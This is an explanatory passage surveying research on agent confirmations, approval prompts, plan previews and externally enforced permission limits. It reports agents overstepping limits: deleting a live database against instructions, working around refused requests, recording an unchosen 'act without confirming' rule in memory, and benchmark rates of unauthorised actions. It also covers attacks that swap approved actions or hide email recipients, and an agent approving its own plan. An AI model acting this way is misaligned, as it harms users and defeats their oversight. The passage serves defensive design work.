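User reports give a rough idea of how the two possible mistakes compare. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, most of them about coding tools or running models. They used a language model to find 6,623 passages in which an agent had handled a delegated task in a way the user didn't expect.

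In 276 of the passages (4.2 percent), the agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. In 81 (1.2 percent), it asked when it should have carried on. Complaints about failing to ask were more than three times as common as complaints about asking unnecessarily. Another 498 passages described work outside the scope of the task, and asking the user first might have caught some of that too.

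These counts don't measure how often agents make either mistake, because people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about an unnecessary question. Mittal and colleagues showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users and asked which ones they had encountered. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had essentially no correlation with how many of these users had experienced it.

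The same users rated needless asking 1.93 out of 5 for seriousness on average, one of the lowest scores. They considered failing to ask both serious and hard to notice. This supports treating $L$ as large compared with $c$, and it suggests that users can't rely on spotting the mistake later. But only 14 to 17 people rated each failure, and they were judging a short written scenario. Repeated needless questions over a day may annoy people far more than a single one in a scenario.

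### Confirmations during a long run

The rule above treats each action separately, but in a long task one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) works out when an agent should stop and let the user check its progress.

In an initial study, eight people supervised agents on tasks such as booking travel and editing images. They typically looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, went back through the history from the beginning to find the first bad step. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check.

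The model turns this pattern into expected time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step $i$ of a run with $N$ steps, and the next check comes after step $j$. Let $a_k$ be the chance that the agent gets step $k$ right. The probability that all the steps since the last check are right is

$$P_{\text{ok}} = a_{i+1}a_{i+2}\cdots a_j$$

and the probability that the first mistake is at step $m$ is

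$$P_m = a_{i+1}\cdots a_{m-1}(1-a_m)$$

If each kind of work takes the same time at every step, the expected time from step $i$ to the end of the task is

$$T(i,j) = t_{\text{check}} + P_{\text{ok}}V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} P_m\left[(m-i)t_{\text{find}} + t_{\text{fix}} + (j-m+1)t_{\text{redo}} + V(m-1)\right]$$

$V(j)$ is the shortest expected time from step $j$ onwards if the agent chooses its later checks well, and $V(N)$ is zero. The user always spends $t_{\text{check}}$ on the check itself. If everything is right, the run continues from step $j$. If the first mistake was at step $m$, the user inspects the steps one by one until reaching it, then explains the correction. The agent redoes the work from there and chooses its next check starting from step $m-1$, the last step known to be right.

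An algorithm starts at the end of the run, where the user always checks, and works backwards to find the best position for each earlier check. In one example, five steps have success rates of 70, 70, 90, 85 and 85 percent, and all the times involved are equal. Once the user has verified step 1, the best schedule has checks after steps 2 and 3, then none until the end. The user checks less reliable steps more often, and a check takes less time than redoing a long stretch of work.

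Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people who supervised simulated agents filling a shopping cart, editing images and playing the cooking game Overcooked. Compared with checking only at the end, the schedule cut the average time from about 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.54 percent, and 39 of the 48 people (81 percent) preferred it. Runs with an early mistake took about 29 percent less time and those with a mistake in the middle about 2 percent less, but those with a late mistake took 4.5 percent longer.

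The average saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Every paired run used to calculate it contained a mistake, but at the accuracy Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would contain none, and the extra checks would only take up time. Zhou and colleagues also didn't compare the schedule with asking before every action. The accuracy figures came from older agents, and the model would schedule fewer checks for more reliable ones.

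The model also has a more basic limit, which is that it measures only time. It treats an email to the wrong person as a step the agent can redo. Each check comes after the steps it covers, so the user might not see the email until it has been sent. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. A practical agent could use the schedule for reversible work, such as filling a cart, and always ask before paying.

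### What an approval prompt should show

When an agent stops to ask permission, its prompt should give the user enough information to answer, even if they read only a line or two. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners about permission requests. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, and 34 percent said they skim them. Some said they focus on one part, with 32 percent checking the named file and 25 percent the command or title. These are self-reports, so they may well overstate how carefully people read.

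For an action such as cancelling the hotel booking, the prompt should show the exact recipient, the item affected, the amount, the effect, and whether the user can undo the action. The details below are invented.

| Part | Too vague | Specific enough to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The hotel | Hotel Aurora in Lisbon, through your account on its own site |
| Object | Your booking | Booking 4471, one room, two nights from 12 March |
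| Amount | Fees may apply | A fee of €85, charged to the card ending 2210 |
| Effect | Update your trip | The hotel releases the room and keeps the fee |
| Undo | Nothing shown | No. You can book again at today's price of €310 if a room is left |

For an email, the prompt must list every recipient, including anyone copied, and show the full text and attachments. For a deletion, it should show the number of files and their total size, both read from the disk. This would have alerted Davidov that the deletion included his wife's photographs.

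Products rarely make it clear enough whether an action can be undone. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners worry about deletions partly because recovery would be hard, and one interviewee relied on backups and version control to make mistakes recoverable. They recommend that prompts state whether the user can roll an action back, and how. Products could then reserve stronger warnings for irreversible actions, which would also keep those warnings rare enough to stand out.

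The options in a permission prompt also matter. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues propose separate ways to refuse one action and to rule out a whole approach. For the trip folder, "don't delete it permanently" would still allow the agent to move it to the trash, while "leave the folder alone" would not. The harness can easily block a single call, but ruling out an approach is harder to enforce because something has to recognise every other call that would have the same result.

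An agent can also mistake approval of one action for permission to take others. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asks an agent to delete a file they added that morning. When the agent asks for confirmation, the user tells it to just do it. The agent then saves a note that the user prefers action over confirmation, "even for irreversible actions". The user never chose that rule and was only replying impatiently about one unimportant file. To prevent this, the harness can keep permissions outside the agent's memory and apply each approval only to the action on the screen.

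### Binding the approval to the action

Even an accurate prompt gives no protection if the agent can run something else after the click. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, compare this with online payments. European rules require a payer's authentication code to be tied to the amount and the payee, and changing either one makes the code invalid. An agent's approval should likewise cover one exact action. In the design they tested, this works roughly as follows:

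1. Software outside the agent's control converts the tool call to a standard form and stores it.
2. It computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the call changes.
3. It builds the prompt from the stored call and labels any explanation from the agent as untrusted.
4. The user approves that digest. The approval expires after a while and works only once.
5. The software runs the stored call. A different call needs a new approval.

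Without this link, an approval may cover a whole session or tool. An attacker who controls the agent, for example through instructions hidden in a web page, could then get the user to approve a harmless call and run a harmful one. An approval bound to one call can still mislead the user if the agent writes the description. In one test, the agent was supposed to email a report to the user's boss, but it added a hidden copy to an outsider and left that out of its description. Kodathala and colleagues gave the request to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when they saw the agent's description and refused it when the prompt was generated from the call itself.

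In the wider tests, too, attackers could always swap the action when approvals weren't bound to it, and the reference design stopped them. In half of the agent frameworks where Kodathala and colleagues could measure binding, the action could still change after approval. Prompts built from the call helped the language models catch far more attacks, but also made them refuse some harmless requests.

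No people took part in these tests, so they show that binding works but not that users will read the prompt. The design also didn't solve approval fatigue. When the agent sent a flood of requests, a simulated human approver still let the attack through about half the time. Showing the prompt on a separate phone had no measurable benefit over a trusted prompt on the user's own computer, which is convenient because reaching for a phone would make every interruption more disruptive.

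Binding is easiest when the call contains all the important details, which a click on a web page doesn't. If the agent is about to press "Confirm" on the hotel's site, the harness may have only the button's label and position, and it has to get the fee from the page. Agents can misread pages. In another of Fowler's tests, Operator missed a minus sign and reported a $13 discount on his internet bill as a $13 plan. The fee might also change between the prompt and the click, so the harness should read the page again just before clicking and ask again if anything has changed. A connector could do better by sending the hotel the booking number and the highest fee the user has approved, so that the hotel's server can reject the cancellation if the fee has gone up.

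## Show the plan first and let the user change it

Approval prompts come one at a time, so a user can answer each one sensibly and still get the wrong result. Suppose the user wanted to postpone the trip, but the agent planned to cancel it. A prompt to cancel the March booking looks right, because a postponed trip doesn't need that booking either. The mistake becomes obvious only when a later prompt shows a message telling the colleague that the trip is off. By then the hotel has charged a fee that a change of dates might have avoided.

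A plan preview lists the intended steps before the agent starts, so the user sees the cancellation and the email on one screen. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues argue in *Magentic-UI* (2025) that correcting a misunderstanding at this point takes much less effort than correcting it after a run of minutes or hours. A plan can also prompt the user to share knowledge that the agent had no reason to ask for. In their example, a user wants a charger for a Surface laptop, and the agent plans to look on Amazon. The request is clear, but the user may know that only Microsoft's site officially sells the charger.

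How much time showing the plan first saves depends on how often users notice mistakes in it. Suppose reading a plan takes one minute, a misunderstood run wastes 30 minutes, and the agent misunderstands one request in ten. Users then spend ten minutes reading plans for every misunderstanding, so showing plans saves time only if users catch more than a third of the misunderstandings. If a misunderstood run also does permanent damage, showing plans is worthwhile even if users catch fewer.

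### From a draft to an enforceable plan

A plan preview that controls the agent, and doesn't only inform the user, needs roughly these steps:

1. The agent reads what it needs, such as the hotel's cancellation terms, and asks about anything unclear. It can't change anything yet.
2. It drafts the steps and marks those with effects outside the conversation. The harness checks these marks against the tools each step needs.
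3. The user edits, removes or reorders steps, then accepts the plan.
4. The harness stores the accepted version and compares each tool call with it. A call that no step covers needs a new approval.
5. If a result makes the plan unworkable, the agent stops and proposes a revision.

The harness should enforce the read-only stage, as Microsoft researchers learned when they built a plan mode for Excel (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026, *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*). They first gave one agent instructions for both planning and acting, but it sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet while it was still planning. They then split the work between two agents and gave the planning agent no editing tools.

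The table shows a plan preview for the cancelled trip, with invented details.

| Draft step | Effect outside the conversation | User's change | What the harness then allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the hotel's cancellation terms | None | None | Reading the booking page |
| 2. Email the colleague that the trip is off | One message, which nobody can recall | Moves it after the cancellation | One message to that address, with the accepted text |
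| 3. Cancel booking 4471 | The hotel releases the room and charges €85 | Moves it before the email | One cancellation of that booking, for a fee of up to €85 |
| 4. Move the 12 March meeting to 19 March | The other guests get a notice | None | One change to that entry |
| 5. Delete the trip folder permanently | 14 files disappear | Removes the step | No changes to the folder |

The user moves the email after the cancellation so that the colleague gets no email if the cancellation fails. This works only if the harness holds the email back until the hotel has confirmed the cancellation.

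### Planning together in Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI is an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research. A lead agent drafts the plan and hands each step to another agent that browses the web, writes code or handles files. Three of its controls combine a plan preview with later checks:

- In co-planning, the user edits the list of steps directly or asks for changes in a message. Nothing starts until the user accepts the plan.
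- In co-tasking, the user can pause the run, take over the browser and hand it back. The agent can ask for help, and it needs the user's approval for a new plan.
- Action guards stop risky actions during the run. Developers label each kind of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system asks the user about the first kind, such as uploading a file, and lets the last kind, such as scrolling, go ahead. A second model decides whether to ask about the uncertain ones, such as clicks.

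Mozannar and colleagues tested how much a user's help improves results by having a language model play the user. They used 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and code. The system answered 30.3 percent correctly by itself. It answered 51.9 percent correctly with a simulated user who had a human-written solution plan for each question, and 42.6 percent with one who had no plans but used a stronger model. Good advice clearly helps, but the simulated user with the plans also supplied the final answer in 18 percent of the tasks, so co-planning can't explain all of the improvement.

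Twelve people then used the system for an hour each, running three tasks at once, such as ordering a pizza and comparing aquarium ticket prices. Seven edited plans to add their own preferences. Three were disappointed that the system didn't adopt their changes, and three thought it excessive to have to approve a new plan they had just asked for.

The researchers also tried 24 attacks, including web pages with malicious instructions. None worked with the default protections, but those included a sandbox and a browser without the user's logins, so we can't tell from this test how much plan approval contributed. With the protections switched off, the researchers got the agent to log in to Magentic-UI's own interface and approve its own actions, which is why an agent should not be able to press the button that accepts a plan.

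### How often users reject or change plans

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents but only 3 percent of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely. That is plausible, but the announcement gives no sample size, time period or reasons for the rejections. A developer might reject a plan that contains no dangerous action because it overlooks a requirement or because reading it gave them a better idea.

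The tasks people plan probably also differ from those that trigger permission requests. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners, who often gave small changes straight to the agent and planned more for large, unfamiliar or sensitive work. By contrast, Anthropic acknowledges that most permission requests are for safe, routine commands, so users would be right to approve most of them.

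A task also has one plan but may have dozens of permission requests. If users refused each request independently with a probability of 3 percent, the chance of at least one refusal in $n$ requests would be

$$1 - 0.97^n$$

If refusals were independent, the chance that a user refuses at least one request would reach 39 percent at about 16 requests and 78 percent at 50. They aren't really independent, but over a whole task users may well intervene as often through prompts as through plans.

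The rejection rate also varies between products. Felder and colleagues cite HULA, a coding tool whose users approved 82 percent of the plans it successfully generated. Yocco suggests that designers aim for users to accept more than 85 percent of plans without edits. Claude Code would miss that target by a wide margin. But a product could also reach the target because its users had stopped reading the plans. Yocco also proposes a better test of attention, in which designers hide the plan and ask people ten seconds later to list its steps.

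Interviews suggest that many people read plans quickly. Six of Felder and colleagues' ten interviewees described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or approving them with little scrutiny, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One said repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Some accepted a plan because they could reverse the work or expected to inspect the code later. That is reasonable for code, but a user who accepts a plan to cancel a hotel booking can't inspect the cancellation before it takes effect.

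Kumar and colleagues saw similar behaviour when 24 people used Excel with and without the plan mode. Ten changed the first plan and only two edited it directly, although 14 spoke well of being able to. They answered questions much more readily, responding to 88 of the 99 the agent asked before drafting its plans. With the plan mode, people spent fewer turns correcting the finished spreadsheet (an average of 1.4, against 2.2 without it), but the whole task took longer (10.4 minutes against 8.8), and the spreadsheets were much the same.

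The tasks were short, and most participants had never used a spreadsheet agent. Still, the results suggest that an agent should ask the user about important choices as well as list them in the plan. A user may think more carefully when asked "Do you still need the trip documents?" than when the same choice appears as step 5 of a plan.

### Plausible plans with mistakes in them

People can also read a plan and miss what is wrong with it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. Three of the initial plans were good and three had flaws. The four groups of participants differed in whether they could edit the plan and whether they could check and correct each step during the run. All participants reported whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result.

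The first two columns of figures below come from the group that could do neither, and the last from the group that could only edit the plan.

| Task | Initial plan | Trusted the plan | Correct results without editing | Correct results with editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and sell currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 10% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 66% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 36% |
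| Change an alarm | Good | 94% | 95% | 75% |
| Book flights | Good | 87% | 98% | 92% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% | 3% |

The currency task is the clearest case of misplaced trust. Its plan put two transactions into one step, but the system could perform only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction. Participants had learned this rule in a tutorial, yet most trusted the plan, and only about one in ten of those who could edit it got a correct result. That is well below the earlier example's threshold, where reading plans was worthwhile only if users caught more than a third of the misunderstandings.

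He et al. conclude that plausible plans mislead people, and report that few participants judged the flawed plans correctly. The credit card task makes that result look worse than it was. Its plan counted as flawed because one step didn't match the intended action. The agent still paid the bill correctly 78 percent of the time, so the 79 percent of participants who trusted the plan weren't being especially careless.

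Editing the plan significantly improved results on the currency task but significantly worsened them on the alarm task, where the plan was already right. The differences in the other four tasks weren't significant. People who edited plans also reported more mental effort and frustration.

The trip to Japan failed for another reason. The plan was good, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people check each step but not edit the plan raised the success rate from 6 to 23 percent. In the study by He and colleagues, involving users during the run brought more consistent benefits than involving them in planning.

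The model is several generations old, and no participant risked their own money. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but that could make the remaining ones harder to notice.

One response to these results is to show the user more than a list of steps. Felder and colleagues interviewed someone whose plan was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki, which the steps would not have revealed. Their system, Waypoint, therefore shows the plan's assumptions, its decisions and the criteria for judging the finished work, and lets users challenge each of them. For the trip, the assumption "you no longer need the receipts" would be easier to reject than a step called "tidy up the documents".

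Sixteen developers compared Waypoint with the plan modes in Claude Code and Codex. With Waypoint, more of their changes were about what the software should do and how to verify it, and fewer were about how the plan was presented. They reported feeling more in control but took longer. The extra time would be worthwhile if it prevented enough mistakes, but their reports of feeling in control can't show whether it did.

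### When later steps depend on earlier results

Even a careful reader can't check a step whose details don't exist yet. The agent may find that the hotel offers a free change of dates, so the rest of the plan no longer makes sense. Magentic-UI then asks the user to approve a new plan. The Excel plan mode lets users run the first few steps and look at the result before continuing, and six of the 24 participants did this.

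*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes Pista, a spreadsheet agent that carries this idea further. Pista shows an overview of its intended actions, then pauses after each change to data or formulas and each decision that affects later steps. At each pause, the user sees the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills, and can ask questions or correct just that step.

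Eight people tried an early version of Pista, and five were reluctant to correct a step because they couldn't predict how that would affect later ones. The researchers therefore added branches. If a correction affects later steps, Pista redoes them on a new branch and keeps the old version for comparison.

Sixteen people then did one financial task with Pista and another with the same agent stripped of these features.

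| Average result | Pista | Stripped-down agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements completed | 53% | 50% |
| Problems found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |
| Points in people's explanations of what the agent did | 4.38 | 2.94 |

People understood the agent's work better and wrote shorter prompts with Pista, and both differences were statistically significant. They also needed fewer prompts, although Sabouri and colleagues give two different averages for Pista (3.18 and 2.19), compared with 4.00 for the other agent. The evidence that people got better results is weak. Success rates were almost equal, and the researchers report no significance test for the number of problems found, which includes problems the tool itself pointed out.

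Better understanding may also make people less careful. One participant trusted Pista more and so felt less need to check thoroughly. Pista pauses after changing the spreadsheet, which is fine when the user can return to an earlier branch, but an agent that sends emails would have to pause before sending them.

### Keeping the agent to the plan

An agent can still depart from a plan written in ordinary language. A step like "tidy up the trip folder" could cover renaming the files or deleting them all. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that Magentic-UI's agents often did more in a step than the step's description suggested. The agents can take several actions within one step and change their approach without consulting the lead agent.

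*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four language models and eight variations of the plan. The agent solved more problems with a standard plan than with none, and repeating the plan at intervals reduced violations of it. A poor plan led to worse results than no plan, so an agent that follows a user's bad edit may do worse than one left alone.

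But a reminder is only more text in the prompt, and the model can still depart from it. The harness can enforce the plan by turning each accepted step into a permitted action with fixed details, as in the last column of the trip's plan. If the model tries to cancel a different booking, the call fails. Requiring every call to match exactly would be too strict, because agents often need to retry or look something up, and each mismatch would bring back an approval prompt. It seems better to let the agent read mostly without checks and match only the calls that change something. Even then, the harness can't easily match a click or a long shell command to a step.

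Tests of whether agents follow plans may not measure what the user cares about. The scoring guide in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) ignores extra actions unless they replace a planned step or prevent its completion. If the agent revises its plan, the evaluator judges it by the revised version. These rules make sense for measuring whether an agent completes its plan, but an agent that completed every step for the trip and also deleted the documents could get full marks, even though the user had removed that deletion from the plan.

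A completed step also doesn't prove that the right thing happened. *Task-State Governance* (2026) discusses Plover, an agent with editable plans that inspects the plan's progress and the screen. The paper's own approach is to read the application's state again and check that the target has changed as intended and protected facts haven't. For the trip, this would mean confirming with the hotel's site that booking 4471 is cancelled and the user's summer booking is still there.

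### Dry runs and before-and-after comparisons

A dry run works out what a plan would do without making the changes. For a deletion, the harness shows the user a list of every file the command would remove. Chen and colleagues list dry runs, along with drafts and recycle bins, among the ways to make an agent's actions easier to reverse.

He and colleagues suggest letting the agent complete a simulated run first, so the user can inspect the outcome before deciding whether to step in. They also suggest showing the predicted action beside each step while the user edits the plan. In the currency task, people would have seen one transaction where they expected two.

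A before-and-after comparison presents the result of a dry run as a set of changes. For the trip, it might look like this:

| Item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Booking 4471 | Confirmed, two nights | Cancelled, with a fee of €85 |
| Meeting with the colleague | 12 March | 19 March |
| Sent mail | No message about the trip | One message to the colleague, shown in full |
| Trip folder | 14 files | 14 files, unchanged |

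Long comparisons are hard to read. Sabouri and colleagues propose a "semantic diff", which shows the operation behind a set of changes instead of every changed item. If one lookup formula changes 500 cells, the user sees the formula once, with an explanation. This suits spreadsheets well, but for a deletion it could hide what would be lost. Nick Davidov, for example, might have seen only the removal of a supposedly empty folder. A safer comparison would show both the operation and its measured effect, such as "Remove the temporary folder: 15,000 photographs, 15 years".

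Dry runs are easiest with files, because the harness can examine them without changing them. If a hotel's site has no test mode, the agent can only open the cancellation page, read the fee and stop before the last click. It can't find out whether the cancellation will succeed. For accounts like this, the preview should mark the "after" column as partly a forecast.

As with a fee on a web page, the harness has to check again just before acting. If the folder now holds 15 files, it should stop and show the user a new comparison. Staging avoids some of this by making the changes to a copy first, but the agent can't do that with a hotel cancellation.

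## Set limits in advance and enforce them outside the model

A user who never wants an agent to delete files permanently shouldn't have to check every plan for that step. A limit set in advance covers every run if ordinary software outside the model enforces it.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but by his account it then deleted the app's live database. His instruction was only text in the prompt, and the agent still had access to the database. In response, Replit's chief executive announced that the product would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones. With that separation, an agent that ignores such an instruction can damage only test data.

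A model can fail to follow an instruction in its prompt. Because models usually comply, it is easy to mistake such an instruction for an enforced limit. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives the example of a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting" and then found it deleting messages from her inbox.

A limit outside the model also has to apply to the agent. Amazon's two-person sign-off didn't stop Kiro, because the agent had inherited an engineer's access. If Kiro had run under its own account, with only the rights it needed to fix the bug, the rule would probably have stopped it.

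### How often agents exceed their instructions

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents exceed their limits when nothing enforces them. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent. For each task, they listed the user's instruction, what counts as completing it, and specific actions that go beyond it. In one task, the user asks for help with a compilation error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent completes the task by reporting the correct fix, but it first goes beyond the instruction by posting sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

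The simulated services never blocked the forbidden action, but the agent could finish every task without it. Four models, each tested at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, produced 6,864 runs. The agents took the forbidden action in 19.2 percent of them. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for one setup with GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 percent for one with GLM 5.3. It was almost the same at high reasoning effort (19.1 percent) as at low (19.3 percent).

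On matched pairs of tasks, agents overreached more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 percent of runs) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6 percent). A product that only filters out attacks would therefore miss much of the overreach.

Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from cases where agents had already overstepped, and each task puts the agent under some pressure to do so again. Their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them is therefore too strong. However, they counted only the actions on their lists, so they may have missed other overreach in the same runs.

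Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*. Each of their 648 tasks has a permitted route that works but takes effort, and a tempting shortcut that the agent isn't authorised to take. For example, an agent drafting a follow-up email has the contact record it needs, but it can also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox.

Cao and colleagues tested 13 models. Those that completed at least 90 percent of the tasks took an unauthorised action in 43 to 61 percent of runs. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest rate, 3 percent, but completed only 27 percent of its tasks. The researchers call this a stress test and don't offer it as an estimate of ordinary use. They found at least one successful run without a violation for 86 percent of the tasks they analysed, so overreach was usually avoidable. But a person checked 20 of the tasks and found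 the permitted route feasible in only 70 percent, so some violations may come from faulty tasks.

The most common violation was reading more data than the task needed, typically early in the run, while agents tended to expand the task later. A user who restricts only sending, spending and deleting would therefore not prevent the most common violation.

Neither benchmark tested enforced limits, so they show why users might want limits but not how well limits work. In some cases, a simple limit would clearly be enough. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who asks which emails she could archive or delete, and an agent that deletes a few while compiling the list. A read-only mail connection would have blocked the deletions. Limits help much less when the task requires the same access that the agent could misuse, because an agent that has to delete some emails can also delete the wrong ones.

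### Where a limit can sit

Several pieces of software can refuse an agent's action. The table shows a possible limit for the cancelled trip at each of them.

| Layer | Limit for the trip | What enforces it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account scope | The connector can edit calendar entries but not delete them | The calendar service | Harmful edits, such as moving the wrong meeting |
| Standing rule | Ask before any payment, and never delete permanently | The harness | Actions the harness can't identify, such as a click on "Confirm" |
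| Command filter | Refuse commands that match a list of deletion commands | The harness | A script that deletes the same files another way |
| Sandbox | Commands can change files only in one working folder | The operating system | Actions through a connector, which happen on another server |
| Operating-system control | The agent's app can control Mail but not Photos | The operating system | Anything the agent does inside Mail |

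A standing rule is a permission (allow, ask or never) that is set in advance and covers all later actions of one kind. Claude Code has rules like this for tools, commands, file paths and web domains. Codex combines fixed policies with a sandbox.

Command filters are probably the easiest layer to get around by accident. They typically compare the text of a command with a pattern, so a filter that blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, won't match a Python script that deletes the same files. Allow rules can permit more than the user intended. A user who lets the agent run any Python script without asking has also allowed it to delete files, send data and start other programs. A sandbox limits what a command can do, however the agent words it. If the trip folder lies outside the area where the agent can write, the operating system blocks the deletion whether the agent uses `rm` or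 Python.

With several layers, a limit can get lost between them. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly, but then gives the agent a credential that just permits sending mail. The mail service checks the credential, finds it valid and delivers the summary to Bob. Every component has followed its own rule. In simplified form, Zhou and Zhang's condition for avoiding this is

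$$E \subseteq P$$

where $P$ is the set of effects the user's policy allows and $E$ is the set of effects that the credentials and checks let through. Sending the summary to Bob is in $E$ but not in $P$. To fix this, either the mail service has to check the recipient and the content, or the harness has to do so before the request leaves.

Limits on amounts are also hard to enforce. Suppose the user allows one purchase and the agent gives two sub-agents permission to buy one item each. Each sub-agent stays within its limit, but the user gets two items. A single agent can also buy twice if the first purchase goes through but the confirmation doesn't arrive, and the agent tries again. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared record of how much of the limit remains. Each agent must reserve the amount it needs in this record before making a purchase. If it's unclear whether the purchase went through, the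 reservation stays in place until someone finds out.

They also point out that an agent's choice of plan determines which permissions it needs. An agent might analyse some records on the user's machine or send them to an outside service. Even if it requests only the permissions it needs to use the service, those may be more than the task requires. The agent should therefore look first for an adequate plan within its existing permissions, and ask for more only if it can't find one.

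### New file controls in macOS and Windows

Operating systems already had permissions for apps, but some were too broad for agents. According to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*, apps need the user's consent before they can open files in places such as Documents, Downloads and the Desktop. An app can access the whole disk only if the user adds it in the system settings, but that is far more access than an agent needs to tidy one folder.

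*macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* (Viticci, 2026) reports that Apple announced changes to full disk access in October 2026 and included them in a test version of macOS 27.3 in November. The changes include new dialogs that explain the risks of granting this access. *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) links the changes to worries about agents.

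*macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026), quoting the news site 9to5Mac, reports that a single switch in macOS 27.2 could let an app read and send email, edit photos, record the screen and control any other app. Version 27.3 splits that switch into two permissions. One is for assistive technologies, such as those used by disabled people, and developers have to go through a separate process to use it. The other is for automation tools, and users can choose which apps such a tool may control, for instance Mail but not Messages. *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 2026) reports that a later test version adds "Private Folders", which lets an app request particular sensitive folders instead of the full disk.

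Microsoft has made a similar change. Windows Report's *Windows 11 AI File Access Triggers Backlash, Microsoft Adds Consent Prompts* describes separate permissions for each agent to access six folders that hold most personal files. When an agent requests access, the user can allow it once, allow it always or refuse.

These controls narrow an agent's reach, but they apply to apps and folders rather than to the task the user gave the agent. A folder permission wouldn't have protected the Davidovs' photographs if the agent was allowed to change the folder they were in. On macOS, a command-line program also generally gets the file access of the terminal app that started it. A user who once gave the terminal full disk access may therefore have given it to an agent that runs there, much as the engineer's access passed to Kiro.

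Apple has also removed one prompt. According to release notes quoted in Crosley's *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*, macOS used to ask when an app tried to open data belonging to another developer's app. It now refuses unless the user allows access in the settings. This turns an "ask" into a "never" that the user can override, which may well protect people better than another prompt.

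### From a user's wishes to an enforced rule

Before software can enforce a limit, someone has to state it and something has to turn it into an exact rule. Michael and Roesner compared how 21 proposed systems from 2024 to 2026 handle this:

- Users state a policy in several ways. In six systems, they can write it in ordinary language. Five others ask for nothing and predict a policy from the request and its context, and one predicts it from the user's past decisions. The rest include fixed choices like those on a phone, structured rules, and labels that mark data as private or public. One system, AgentSpec, even lets users write their own code.
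- Some systems use the user's choice directly as the internal rule or convert it with ordinary software. Others have a model interpret what the user wrote.
- At run time, ordinary code may compare each action with the rule, or the user may decide. Some systems rely on a model to judge the action or to write the code that checks it, and some leave enforcement to the tool's provider.

Michael and Roesner checked systems for three qualities: little effort for the user, formally defined rules, and deterministic enforcement, in which the same action under the same rule always gets the same answer. Twelve systems kept effort low, eleven had formally defined rules, and twelve had deterministic enforcement. Of the twelve low-effort systems, five also had deterministic enforcement and two had formally defined rules, but none had all three qualities.

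AC4A and Prudentia came close. AC4A lets users state policies in ordinary language or pick from options, but it doesn't fully define its formal rules, and it relies on tool providers for enforcement code, which may itself use AI. Prudentia has formal rules and enforces them deterministically, but it asks the user to decide too often.

Michael and Roesner think that a system with all three is technically achievable and are surprised that nobody has built one. A likely obstacle is translating ordinary language into formal rules. Ordinary language is easy for people because it leaves out details that a formal rule must include. If a model fills in those details, it can misread the user, and deterministic code will then enforce the wrong rule every time. If the user fills them in, the system no longer requires little effort from the user.

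Yan's results indicate how large the translation errors can be. In Yan's system, people set rules for consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, and a model decides which consequences each tool has. On 100 tools it hadn't seen, including deliberately difficult ones, the model matched all the human labels for 69 percent of the tools and the main action for 90 percent. Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action across all 120 tools. The rules failed to stop 14 percent of the tools they should have blocked, and blocked 4 percent that they shouldn't have. Referring uncertain cases to the user cut the misses to 11 percent but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7 percent.

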